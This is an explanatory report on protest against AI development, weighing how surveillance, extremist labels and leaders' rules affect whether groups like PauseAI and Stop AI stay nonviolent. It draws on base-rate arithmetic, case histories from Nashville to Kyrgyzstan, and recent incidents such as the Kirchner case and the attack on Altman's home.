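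In 2025, in a case unrelated to opposition to AI, OpenAI staff debated whether to tell police about a ChatGPT user whose account had alarmed them. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account instead. Eight months later, the user killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Local police already knew about other worrying behavior by the killer, so a report from OpenAI might have changed nothing. But executives who remember the case will find it hard to ignore alarming messages.

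A missed attacker may kill someone, whereas a mistaken report may lead to an unpleasant police visit for an innocent person. Comparing one error of each kind favours reporting everyone, but the comparison changes when mistaken reports greatly outnumber attackers.

### Why most people a screen flags are harmless

Suppose that 100,000 people in a region post angrily about AI and that 20 of them will try to hurt someone. A program reads all the posts. It flags 90% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones, which would be an astonishingly good performance for software guessing at intentions. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

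(b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of dangerous people in the group, s is the share of them that the program catches, and f is the share of harmless people it flags by mistake. Here b is 0.0002, s is 0.9 and f is 0.01, which gives 1.8%. The program has found 18 dangerous people and mixed them in with about 1,000 harmless ones.

The table compares this with an equally accurate screen of a much smaller group, people reported for threatening a particular person or scouting a particular place. All the numbers are invented.

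| | Everyone who posts angrily | People reported over a specific target |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100,000 | 500 |
| Dangerous people among them | 20 | 10 |
| Dangerous people flagged | 18 | 9 |
| Harmless people flagged | 1,000 | 5 |
| Chance that a flagged person is dangerous | 1.8% | 64% |
| Time to check them all, at 20 hours each | 20,360 hours | 280 hours |

The second screen does better because dangerous people are 100 times as common in the group it examines. But it misses 11 of the region's 20 dangerous people, while the first misses two, and a supporter of broad monitoring could fairly call that a serious loss.

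Police would gain from the broad screen only if they could investigate the people it flagged. An officer who works 2,000 hours a year could check about 100 of the 1,018 flagged posters, and on average she would reach fewer than two of the 18 dangerous ones. She could check everyone the narrow screen flagged in seven weeks, including all nine dangerous posters among them. With 11 officers, police could check everyone the broad screen flagged and find twice as many dangerous posters, but they would also investigate 1,000 innocent people.

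The harm to those 1,000 people depends on what happens after they are flagged. If an officer reads a post, sees that it is a joke and moves on, she loses a few minutes. If she instead shares a file on the person across the national network of fusion centers, it could affect them for years. A real screening program would also make more mistakes than this one. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless people, about 5,000 would be flagged.

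### What labels and surveillance do to activists

Officials can repeat a label without checking it. Between December 2022 and May 2023, Georgia authorities obtained at least 17 arrest warrants in connection with protests near Atlanta over a police training center. The warrants covered protesters, a legal observer and three people who ran a bail fund. In sworn statements, officers told judges that DHS had classified a protest group there as "Domestic Violent Extremists". The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023) wrote that DHS had never done so, but had encouraged the mistake by using the term loosely. Officers may treat an intelligence bulletin as a finding even if the analysts who wrote it see it as background reading.

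American authorities have monitored peaceful movements before. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on activists, including opponents of fracking, The Intercept noted. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likened the data center bulletin to the surveillance of civil rights marchers and antiwar protesters in the 1960s and 1970s. The comparison overstates what Philadelphia's analysts did, because the FBI's COINTELPRO program, which ran from 1956 to 1971, used informers, forged letters and rumors to break up political groups, and its targets included Martin Luther King Jr. Still, officials have often been wrong in the past about which movements were dangerous.

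These cases show abuse and error, but not how much they reduced protest. *The Consequences of Soft Repression* (Jämte and Ellefsen, 2020) looks more closely at how people react to an official label. In 2011 the Swedish government began a campaign against what it called "violence-affirming extremism", a category that included people who merely approved of violence. From 2014 a national coordinator encouraged towns to draw up plans, and teachers and social workers joined the police in looking for people at risk. The coordinator publicly named four radical left-wing groups. The researchers interviewed 31 activists, 20 of them from the named groups, and compared the groups' tactics using the movement's own reports of its protests from 1997 to 2016.

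| Group | Share of its protests that were violent | How it organized |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to Everyone | 0.5% | Openly |
| Anarchosyndicalist Youth Federation | 1.0% | Openly |
| Anti-Fascist Action | 53.3% | Secretively |
| Revolutionary Front | 67.6% | Secretively |

The violence figures include attacks on property as well as people. Everything to Everyone reported 218 protests, of which one (0.5%) was violent, yet the government gave it the same label as a group that used violence in two-thirds of its protests.

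Jämte and Ellefsen found that the label did the most damage to the open groups. Some members said it could keep them out of schools and public venues where they had once recruited. Many activists feared the social consequences of being publicly linked to a named group, so they talked less about their politics and watched their own behavior, which made recruiting harder. The secretive groups did not need school bookstalls or public sympathy. Some activists took the label as a compliment, describing it as "a feather in [their] cap".

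Members of the open groups also worried about the people the label might attract. One woman in the youth federation said that describing the federation as a gang of violent troublemakers could attract people who liked violence and put off those who didn't. Others feared losing contact with moderate organizations. The researchers cite earlier work showing that Swedish protests that radicals and moderates staged together rarely turned violent, so isolating a radical group could remove a restraint on it.

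The study records what activists believed, and activists have an interest in saying that government pressure doesn't work. The researchers also had more trouble reaching members of the secretive groups, so the evidence that the label had little effect on militants is weaker than the evidence that it affected open activists. The Revolutionary Front had dissolved by the end of 2015, a year after the coordinator started work, but the interviews cannot show whether the label had anything to do with it.

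The British evidence is mixed. In the survey of Extinction Rebellion's mailing list, people who had experienced repression were more willing to break rules at a protest, but direct action for animal rights declined after the authorities labeled SHAC a terrorist group. The authorities were also arresting SHAC's organizers, so the label's effect is hard to isolate.

PauseAI has more in common with the open Swedish groups than with the secretive ones. It recruits in public and needs volunteers who can tell their employers about their involvement. If it were labelled extremist, it could lose a meeting room or a software engineer who hopes to work for the government, but the label would have little effect on a man planning an attack by himself.

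### Looking for preparation instead of opinions

The Counter Extremism Project's four signs of danger were a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to carry out an attack and movement towards one. They describe what a person does, whereas the Philadelphia analysts' list mixed threats with political views. A program that scores opinions would give its highest score to a man who attends every rally, calls AI executives murderers and posts about them all day. It might not flag a man who never posts but has been asking a former colleague when a particular executive leaves the office and has started practicing with a gun.

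Police could learn about the second man from the colleague, a relative or a guard who saw him outside the building. Such people come forward only if they trust the police to treat them and their friends fairly. Stop AI's own leaders have warned police about someone they feared might become violent. An organizer who believes that police regard her whole group as extremists would worry that a similar warning would lead them to investigate everyone she works with. Broad monitoring could therefore deprive police of some of the information that narrow monitoring depends on, although no study has measured whether this has happened in the AI movement.

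The Counter Extremism Project notes that information about AI targets is also scattered, since a utility, a contractor, a data center's operator and the local police may each hold only part of it. It recommends that they share what they know. It also wants decisions on new data centers to be made openly, with a real chance for residents to object.

This approach will miss some attackers, because a person can prepare quickly, alone and without telling anyone. The project itself warns against dismissing every hostile comment as empty talk. It cites the Soufan Center, a security research group, which found hundreds of threatening posts about AI but judged them to be only a small fraction of the discussion. Analysts can read a few hundred posts and check whether each one names a target and whether its author seems able to reach it. By that test, Philadelphia's analysts had good reason to look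 into the posts about explosives, but no good reason to include posts that only criticized data centers on environmental or economic grounds.

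## How movement leaders have kept protest nonviolent

Organizers usually know their followers better than the police do, and they can sometimes stop someone from turning violent before the police would have grounds to act. *Nonviolent discipline* means that participants stay nonviolent even when someone provokes or attacks them. Leaders have moral and practical reasons to want it. One practical reason is press coverage. In Wasow's study of the 1960s, reporters wrote about riots rather than rights when protesters turned violent.

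### Rehearsal and written rules

In 1959 James Lawson, a minister studying at Vanderbilt University, began teaching nonviolence to Black students in Nashville, where downtown lunch counters refused to serve them. Lawson recalled weekly meetings of theory and role-playing that autumn, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Nashville Student Movement*. Some students played a white mob while others practiced staying calm. C.T. Vivian, who attended, remembered learning "to take the blows" and to keep his dignity while people spat on him or put out cigarettes on his skin, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Jim Lawson conducts nonviolence workshops in Nashville*.

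Someone who is spat on for the first time has about a second to decide how to respond, and will probably respond angrily. The Nashville students had made that decision weeks earlier, while rehearsing with friends. Rehearsal also lets organizers notice who can't sit still under abuse and find that person another job. The students then built up gradually. On their first visits to the lunch counters, they left when the staff asked them to and went back to the church to discuss what had happened. "You're building an army," Angeline Butler, one of the students, said in an Associated Press story carried by WSLS (2021).

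When the sit-ins grew in February 1960, many newcomers had never attended a workshop, so John Lewis and Bernard LaFayette wrote a leaflet of rules for them, according to History Learning's *Nashville Sit Ins*. Demonstrators were not to hit back or curse. They were to sit up straight, be friendly at all times and report serious incidents to their leader. A leaflet cannot replace three months of practice, but newcomers could learn from it what the group expected, and the demonstrators beside them could remind them of the rules.

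White youths attacked the students later that month, and the students did not fight back. Nashville became the first major Southern city to desegregate its downtown lunch counters. Lawson's training probably helped the students stay calm, but his workshops attracted people who were already willing to try nonviolence, so some might have stayed calm anyway.

### Marshals

Organizers cannot rehearse with everyone when 250,000 people are coming. The White House feared that the March on Washington in August 1963 would end in violence, according to BBC's *Martin Luther King and the race riot that never was*. There had been 1,340 demonstrations in more than 200 cities since May. Bayard Rustin, the march's chief organizer, trained marshals to control the crowd by nonviolent methods, according to the National Park Service.

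Stan Salett, who helped prepare the march's security for the Congress of Racial Equality, describes a plan for ten sections of 50 trained, unarmed people. They were to surround anyone who threatened violence, and they practiced this night after night in July and August. Rustin also brought in off-duty Black police officers from New York, and persuaded the city's police commissioner to waive a rule that officers must always carry a gun, according to JD Supra. He insisted that these officers leave any attack by white right-wing groups to the Washington police, the FBI and the march's own volunteers. Salett doesn't give the reason, but a photograph of Black policemen wrestling with white men would have helped anyone hoping to call the march a riot.

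Rustin organized the marchers as well as the marshals. Each bus had a captain who kept its passengers together, and the organizers asked people to wear their Sunday best and leave the city the same day. The marshals mostly directed marchers and traffic. Because there was no violence, the march is poor evidence that marshals can stop a fight.

### Calling off a campaign

In early 1922 Gandhi was about to begin mass civil disobedience against British rule in Bardoli, a district in western India. On February 4 marchers in Chauri Chaura, hundreds of miles away, set fire to a police station and killed more than 20 policemen. On February 9 Gandhi still wrote that defensive civil disobedience "must continue at any cost", according to GandhiServe's chronology. The next day he told Congress workers that he was stopping the movement. The Congress Working Committee suspended civil disobedience on February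 12, and Gandhi began a five-day fast as penance.

Suspending a campaign after violence punishes everyone for what a few people did. Protesters who expect this have a reason to restrain each other. But the people of Bardoli had killed nobody, and their organizers complained that retreat would disgrace the whole country. Gandhi did not lead another national campaign of civil disobedience until 1930, the year of the march at Dharasana. If a leader is known to call off campaigns after violence, opponents can end one by provoking or staging a single riot. Suspension also works only if people obey the leader.

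### Tactics and expulsion in three revolutions

Leaders can also avoid situations where fighting is likely, and keep out people who want to fight. *Making or Breaking Nonviolent Discipline in Civil Resistance Movements* (Pinckney, 2016) compares three uprisings that drove rulers from power after disputed elections.

| | Georgia, 2003 | Serbia, 2000 | Kyrgyzstan, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' message | Always stay peaceful | Mixed, with some ready to answer force in proportion | Stay peaceful unless attacked |
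| Holding buildings | Withdrew from most confrontations | Tried to seize parliament and state television at the end | Central to the campaign |
| Supporters who wanted to fight | Few | Leaders condemned those who went too far | Leaders recruited some of them |
| Repression | Narrow, aimed at leaders | Tear gas and batons | Pitched battles with police |
| Violence by protesters | Almost none | Mostly on the last day | Throughout |

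Violence tended to break out where protesters tried to hold a place. Once a crowd has occupied a government office, the police have to remove the occupiers, who now have something to defend. In Kyrgyzstan, police cleared two occupied buildings, and the opposition fought to take them back the next day. Georgia's protesters usually left when a confrontation seemed likely.

The Serbian student group Otpor stayed peaceful through years of police violence while it was small and well trained. Discipline broke down only when hundreds of thousands of people joined. Selecting members therefore works for a core group but is hard to keep up in a mass movement, and leaders may have to choose between a larger crowd and a calmer one.

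Georgia had the most consistent leaders, the least repression and the shortest campaign, at about three weeks, so the comparison can't show which of these differences did most to keep its protests peaceful.

### Repression, concessions and internal argument

To test such explanations on more cases, Pinckney used a simple model of a protester's choice. She compares peaceful protest with violence by working out, for each,

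b − p × r + p × s.

Here b is what the protester gets from the act itself, r is the government's penalty, s is her own movement's reward (negative if the movement punishes her), and p is the chance that either responds. She stays peaceful if the total is higher for peaceful protest than for violent protest.

An angry protester might value peaceful protest at 10 points and fighting the police at 16 (these numbers are invented). Peaceful protest carries a 20% chance of an arrest that loses her 10 points, so it is worth 8 on average. Fighting carries a 50% chance of a penalty of 20, so it is worth 6, and she stays peaceful. If police start arresting half of the peaceful protesters, peaceful protest falls to 5 and she fights. But if being caught fighting would also get her expelled by her friends, a loss of another 10 points, fighting falls to 1 and she stays peaceful. The movement has then offset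 the effect of the arrests, at least for a protester who minds losing her friends.

Pinckney tested parts of the model on nearly 18,000 actions by opposition campaigns in 14 countries between 1991 and 2012, all during undemocratic periods. He estimated how an action's likelihood of staying nonviolent varied with the campaign and its recent treatment.

| Condition | Likelihood that an action stays nonviolent |
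|---|---|
| Government repressed all recent nonviolent actions, compared with none | 19% lower |
| Highest observed rate of recent concessions, compared with none | Almost 40% lower |
| Hierarchical leadership | 35% lower |
| More visible disagreement inside the campaign | 28% higher |
| Goal of regime change or secession | 22% lower |
| Diverse participants | No measurable effect |

Repression of peaceful protest had the most consistent effect. The predicted likelihood that an action would stay nonviolent fell from about 98% when police had left recent protests alone to about 79% when they had repressed all of them. Repression of the most recent protest made no significant difference by itself, so people seem to have become more violent as repression went on.

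The link between concessions and violence is surprising. Pinckney suggests that success may make leaders complacent or split moderates from radicals. But governments granted concessions after only 2.5% of nonviolent actions, so the estimate depends on unusual cases. Governments may also concede most often when crowds are largest and hardest to control, in which case the crowds would explain both the concessions and the violence.

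The finding on hierarchy is in tension with the work of Wendy Pearlman, a political scientist at Northwestern University. She studied the Palestinian national movement, whose nonviolent protest peaked in the 1980s, according to Northwestern University's *New book looks at why protest movements do or do not use* (2012). Institute for Palestine Studies' *Dynamic Resistance*, a review of her book, quotes her claim that "a movement must be cohesive to use nonviolent protest". By cohesive she means having strong leadership, working institutions and a shared purpose. When these are missing, rival factions can gain attention by attacking someone, and nobody has the authority to stop them.

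The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Almost all the actions in Pinckney's data came from campaigns with either no visible disputes or moderate disagreements over policy, whereas Pearlman was writing about movements breaking into armed rivals. Pinckney suggests that people who can argue openly may feel that the campaign is theirs and want to protect it. Pearlman also says only that cohesion "approximates a necessary condition" for nonviolence, in a passage quoted by civilresistance.info's *Wendy Pearlman*. A united movement can still choose to fight, as Kyrgyzstan's did.

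### The rules of PauseAI and Stop AI

Of the two best-known AI protest groups, PauseAI has the stricter rules. It counts property damage as violence and forbids its volunteers to do anything illegal or disruptive, including chaining doors and blocking streets. In a November 2025 statement, PauseAI US described methods similar to those of Lawson and Rustin. Volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers consult the authorities before a protest, and one volunteer makes sure that nobody blocks the sidewalk. Organizers also check the signs and reject any that someone could read as a threat, such as those with images of blood.

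Stop AI kept the pledge of nonviolence but dropped the ban on lawbreaking. Its founders drew on the political scientist Gene Sharp's 1973 list of nonviolent methods, which includes obstruction and deliberately going to jail. The group calls nonviolent resistance "the only answer" on its website, according to the writer Farahn Morgan (2026). A blockade holds territory, the tactic that went badly in Kyrgyzstan, but on a tiny scale. Pinckney compared tactics across all 14 countries and found no clear evidence that sit-ins and demonstrations led to violence more often than strikes.

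Stop AI controlled its language less well than its actions. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that both organizations had said they do not permit "even joking about violence". Yet Reichstadter wrote in September 2024 that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". PauseAI US would not have allowed that sentence on a placard. Goldman reported that Stop AI's current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". According to Morgan, Reichstadter left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI says it removed him.

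### The Kirchner case

In late October 2025 Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. He wanted a more hopeful message because he thought people who are too frightened "just kind of shut down". Sam Kirchner, the group's other founder, preferred to keep warning of extinction. At a planning meeting on November 16, Kirchner quarreled with the others over the wording for a demonstration and left.

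Hall says Kirchner came to him that evening, asked for access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. Kirchner later apologized. Hall also says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". No court has ruled on the alleged assault, and journalists could not reach Kirchner for comment.

Stop AI expelled him and kept him away from the funds. Members say they called the police on Monday to express concern but nothing came of it. They stayed in touch with him until Thursday evening and say they did not think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon. Early on Friday, November 21, he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over the February blockade, and colleagues who went to look for him found his home unlocked and empty. They contacted the police again and warned the security teams of the major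 AI companies.

Shortly before 11 that morning, the police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. The company told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, WIRED reported, and advised anyone leaving to remove their badge and avoid clothes with its logo. A member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity". Callers said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", Goldman reported. Stop AI said that it knew of no specific threat. It feared that he might obtain a weapon, but police said over the radio that day that he might already have bought weapons. The story may have grown as people passed it on, or the callers may have known something that Stop AI did not.

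There is no report that he attacked anyone. Goldman wrote in April 2026 that he was still missing, and in July Kahan (2026) called his disappearance mysterious in a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet.

Expelling Kirchner protected Stop AI's name and money, but it also separated a distressed man from the people most likely to notice what he did next. Della Porta's account of the Red Brigades suggests that this is risky, because militants who lost touch with moderate friends lost their sense of limits. Stop AI tried to reduce the risk by staying in contact, and its public statement ended by telling Kirchner that its members cared about him and that he had not yet done anything he could not come back from. It also told the police and the companies about him, although he was one of its founders and it knew that reporters would probably hear of it.

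Afterwards, members of Extinction Rebellion began mentoring the group in what they call "regenerative culture", which emphasizes looking after one another, and by April it had five co-leaders. At its last public event of 2025, a vigil at San Francisco's City Hall, members prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies. Morgan quotes Kaufmyn's hope that the message would not be "all doom". These changes address the strain that friends had seen in Kirchner, though nobody can know whether they would have helped him.

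### After the attack on Altman's home

After police arrested a suspect in the April 2026 attack, PauseAI had to explain his presence on its chat server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that moderators had flagged one of his 34 messages as ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in the group, attended none of its events and received no support from it. The group banned him after the news broke. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as is normal after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

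The moderators had few messages to go on, and they did act on the one that worried them. The later ban could protect only the group's reputation. The same man fell silent on Stop AI's forum after asking whether talk of violence was banned, which shows a limit of rules about speech. The rule kept such talk off the forum, but it also meant that if he was considering violence, nobody there would hear more about it or have a chance to argue with him. A moderator who privately asked him why he wanted to know might have learned something, although volunteers don't have time to do that with every odd newcomer.

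PauseAI argues that groups like its own make attacks less likely. It says that without them there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. Pinckney's model supports part of this, because a movement can reward or punish only people who value belonging to it. The suspect had barely joined, so his case is little evidence of whether full membership restrains people. PauseAI also can't identify any attacks that its community may have prevented.

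### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

In her Techdirt article, Weiss-Blatt argues that the campaigners' message undermines their rules, because if everyone is about to die, almost any act to prevent it seems justified. She quotes Kirchner saying in a 2024 interview that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". Stop AI's slogans included "AI Will Kill Us All".

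After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked others to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. The podcaster John Sherman took down an episode about going to jail to stop AI, in which he had interviewed Kirchner.

PauseAI replies that the danger is real and that hiding it would be wrong. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* cites Hinton's warning about extinction and Altman's remark that getting AI wrong could mean "lights out for all of us". The group says that its members are "not so-called doomers" and that it offers hope alongside the warning because it believes a pause is achievable. It also calls violence morally wrong, whatever its effect on the cause.

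Sherman publicly pleaded with Kirchner, saying that violence "would fail miserably". That prediction may well be right, but it gives no reason for restraint to someone who stops believing it. Pinckney expected moral appeals to hold up better, because leaders and followers can reinterpret what is effective whenever a campaign stalls. He did not test moral appeals against appeals to effectiveness, but in the three revolutions he studied, nonviolent discipline was best where leaders' appeals were most consistent.

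Pinckney's finding that campaigns with revolutionary goals were less disciplined gives some support to Weiss-Blatt's argument. But those campaigns sought to overthrow governments, and they faced repression more often. Warnings about AI have reached an enormous audience, and very few of those people have attacked anyone, so belief in the danger can't be enough by itself to cause violence. It might still make a small number of people more likely to attack someone, but no study has measured that effect, and it would be hard to measure with so few attacks. The cautious course for a campaigner who believes the warnings is to state the risk as experts do, with its uncertainty, and to tell frightened listeners in the same speech what they can lawfully do about it.

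### The argument over stronger tactics

In late 2026 some supporters complained that the movement was too mild. About two weeks after the November blockade of Anthropic, Pho described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

Karthik Tadepalli's *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026) criticized the demonstration held on the day of that blockade. He found it well attended and energetic, but "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some signs had jokes that only people in the AI world would understand, and one reminded the company of its own promises. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only self-improving AI. Tadepalli thought a reporter would see a family squabble and conclude that nothing urgent was happening.

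He was asking for plainer language, a smaller step than a blockade. Other campaigners have tried humor. In August, protesters in hot pink vests, dressed as rogue AI agents, carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). The protest drew national attention, and people holding balloons are hard to see as a threat.

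Leaders who reject stronger tactics risk losing impatient members, as PauseAI lost the founders of Stop AI. Hall said Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow pace before he disappeared. Pinckney found signs that discipline weakens as campaigns drag on, though not in every test. A hunger strike or a sit-in might give impatient members a way to show how serious they are without hurting anyone else. It might equally exhaust them and convince them that they have tried everything.

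The friendliness that bothered Tadepalli may also help keep protest nonviolent. Pinckney reasoned that protesters who know people on the other side find it harder to dehumanize them, which makes violence less appealing. His data on diverse campaigns did not support this, but they measured who took part, not whether participants had friends on the other side. One campaigner quoted in Tadepalli's post said of Anthropic's staff, "we actually like these people".

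## How far the evidence applies to AI protest

Most research on repression concerns large movements that confronted governments. The largest AI pause protests have drawn a few hundred people, most of them angry with companies. Because of these and other differences, some findings apply to AI protest better than others.

### When protesters think time is short

People who expect human extinction within a few years are likely to be among the devoted protesters whom penalties barely deter. The studies in which arrests reduced protest are therefore a weaker guide to how the core members of a group like Stop AI would respond to arrest.

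A long prison sentence might affect AI protesters differently from a short one. Someone who expects a catastrophe in three years and receives a three-year term loses all the time in which she thinks she can still make a difference, while a climate activist who expects to campaign for decades loses only a small part of hers. The belief that makes a week in jail trivial could therefore make years in prison an unusually great loss. AI blockaders have so far faced misdemeanor charges, so nobody has seen how they would respond to a long sentence.

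Fear of extinction doesn't determine tactics either, since PauseAI's volunteers share that fear and obey the law. In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage treats it as different from other grievances because the harm has not happened yet. He argues that its power to move people to violence depends on whether the threat seems credible and whether lawful ways of stopping it seem closed. Warnings about AI appear in Senate testimony and in public statements by AI companies' chief executives. If a frightened person reads these warnings accurately, the only further belief they need to justify violence is that no institution will act in time.

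If he is right, research on what governments offer protesters matters more for AI than for most causes. A serious attempt at legislation could weaken that last belief even if it did not reduce the fear. But if a bill takes two years to pass, someone who expects the world to end within one may still conclude that there is no political way to prevent it.

### Small groups on open servers

Four people blocking a door lack the protection from arrest that a large crowd provides. The photographs from Hong Kong and the protest records from Chile are therefore poor guides to whether arrests at Anthropic's entrance will bring more blockaders. The American case against the Earth Liberation Front better shows how prosecution can affect a small group. Stop AI had five co-leaders in April 2026, and jailing them could stop its blockades for a while without changing anyone's mind.

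Della Porta's account of how factions go underground fits AI protest less well for now, because it depends on rivalry within a declining movement. AI protest seems to be growing, so its groups have less reason to compete by using more radical tactics. That could change if the movement suffered a clear defeat and most of its supporters left.

Her militants also drew one another towards violence through years of friendship. On an open chat server, a person can absorb a movement's warnings without making friends. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes the man charged with attacking Altman's home as a regular poster on PauseAI's server, but he posted 34 messages in about two years, roughly one every three weeks. Through such infrequent contact, the group had little chance to radicalize or restrain him, and the studies of leadership and discipline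 are about people who knew their leaders.

The Swedish research on official labels applies more directly, because it found that the label did the most damage to groups that recruited openly. An extremist label could also push AI campaigners from public servers into private chats, where neither moderators nor police would see an alarming message.

### Companies as targets

When police beat people demonstrating against the government, the beating supports the protesters' case, because the police work for the government. The officers who arrested Kaufmyn work for San Francisco, so someone who thought the arrest unfair would have a complaint against the city but no new reason to fear OpenAI. Backfire should therefore bring fewer recruits to a protest against a company than to one against a government. The abortion clinic blockades and the campaign against Huntingdon's animal testing also targeted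 private premises, so they are closer comparisons than Northern Ireland or the second intifada.

A company that acts against protesters can become the target of the anger. In *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, Krištopaitytė (2026) described the company's monitoring as surveillance of its critics, and an angry reader would know whom to blame. The research on states would also become more relevant if the US government began prosecuting critics of AI as agents of China, which some people feared because of the Justice Department's September warning.

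### A worried public and worried staff

Martin thinks backfire requires a sympathetic audience, and AI protesters may have one, since Krištopaitytė reported that 52% of Americans now worry about AI. But the Soufan Center found that angry posts about AI were mostly about the concentration of wealth, the cost of living and indifferent officials. Someone who blames a data center for her electricity bill may dislike OpenAI and still not understand why anyone would go to jail over human extinction.

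Anger at companies may also weaken the finding, which campaigners rely on, that violence repels the public. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. *Beyond Misuse* cites an Emerson College poll from about a week later, in which 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. The Soufan Center found some messages of support for the suspect in the Altman case too, though far fewer. White voters punished the Democrats for the riots of the 1960s, but those riots made people afraid for their own towns, and an attack on one rich man may not have that effect.

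AI protesters also have sympathizers inside the companies they oppose, and several senior people have resigned from leading AI laboratories over safety. Such people can argue with colleagues, brief legislators and speak to reporters, which gives the movement lawful influence that most protest movements lack. Veilleux-Lepage warns that while someone who leaks documents expects the public to force a correction, a researcher who thinks it is too late for that might turn to sabotage. He acknowledges no documented case of a disenchanted AI researcher planning or committing violence. The resignations suggest that worried insiders have found other ways to act.

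### Lone attackers and organized groups

On October 22, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026). McCabe assesses the risk that fear of AI will lead to terrorism, drawing on the anti-AI violence so far and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The record of anti-AI violence is short, and much of it has little to do with the pause movement.

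| Case | Who | Apparent grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in Germany since 2011 | An organized group, Vulkangruppe | Technology's harm to nature |
| Alleged plot in Rome, April 2026 | One suspect | Technology in general |
| Shots at an Indianapolis councilor's home, April 2026 | Unclear | A data center |
| Attack on Altman's home, April 2026 | One man, charged | Human extinction |

Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure, according to ICCT, a counterterrorism research institute in The Hague. Its 2024 attack on a Tesla factory stopped production for several days. Early in 2026 it cut power to thousands of people in Berlin, according to GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. The group is 12 years older than PauseAI. The Rome suspect allegedly drew inspiration from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose campaign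 against technology began in 1978 and killed three people.

Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI can create a grievance, worsen an existing one, or give scattered complaints a single target. The German and Italian cases look like older hostility to technology that could find a new target in AI. If prosecutors are right about the motive, the Altman case is the clearest example of a grievance created by AI.

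Research on armed organizations applies to a group like Vulkangruppe, which has members to lose and secrets that one of them could betray. It applies much less to a man acting alone. He has no comrades who might inform on him, no rivals to outbid, and no leaders to whom a negotiator could offer concessions. Even the threat of prison may mean little to him. The Soufan Center, for example, describes the Altman suspect's writings as moving from an interest in AI safety to endorsing martyrdom.

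Forecasts point towards more violence. In *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025), the risk consultancy RANE judged that AI was very likely to feed existing extremist ideologies and give rise to new ones, though it counted only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks at the time. The Soufan Center expects the true scale of violent resistance to become clear as people lose jobs to AI. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* cautions that it may be too early to speak of an organized movement. None of these forecasts gives a number or a date, so a single attack is enough to make them seem right.

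Hundreds of millions of people have the worries Veilleux-Lepage describes, but he counted less than a handful of alleged attackers. He explains this gap by arguing that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and that other processes push a few people further. This is reasonable, but it means we can't use his theory to tell who is dangerous.

### Whether threats shift to local officials

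Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to switch to easier targets as others gain protection. When chief executives hire more guards, the risk may move to researchers on open university campuses. Where national figures are out of reach, it may move to the local politicians who approved a data center, who seldom have security. This is Lichbach's argument about substitution, applied to targets instead of tactics.

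The Miami Herald reported this as a finding that grievances were already shifting from executives to local officials. *Beyond Misuse* only says that such a shift could happen, and the order of events in April does not support it. The shots at the Indianapolis councilor's home came four days before the attack on Altman's home, and less than a week after the councilor backed a data center in his district. Anger about that decision would explain the shooting without assuming that executives' security had diverted the attacker to a local official.

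Substitution also requires an attacker who would accept either target. A resident furious about a data center's water use wants to change a councilor's vote, while a person who fears superintelligence gains very little by frightening a zoning board in Indiana.

Threats against local officials seem to be growing. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, said threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects, the Miami Herald reported. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) found officials facing threats while residents faced arrest at public meetings. But companies have also been proposing more data centers, which gives more people a local decision to be angry about. To show displacement, researchers would have to find that threats against officials rose fastest where, or when, executives became harder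 to reach.

Lawful opposition to data centers often works. *Beyond Misuse* cites a count in which it helped block or delay projects worth $98 billion between March and June 2025. By Veilleux-Lepage's theory, those victories should make violence less likely because they show residents that somebody is listening. Arresting people who object at public meetings would have the opposite effect. The warning about closed channels therefore applies at least as strongly to county planning hearings as to protests at OpenAI's offices.

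### Whether repression came before the attacks

If repression had produced the violence against AI targets, the attackers should include people whom the police had arrested or watched for protesting. None of the known cases clearly fits. Published accounts of the Altman suspect mention no earlier protest arrest or police surveillance, and the only pushback they record came from PauseAI and Stop AI. He might have been angry about what happened to other protesters, but the writings that investigators describe are about extinction. The spring reports on the Indianapolis shooting named no suspect.

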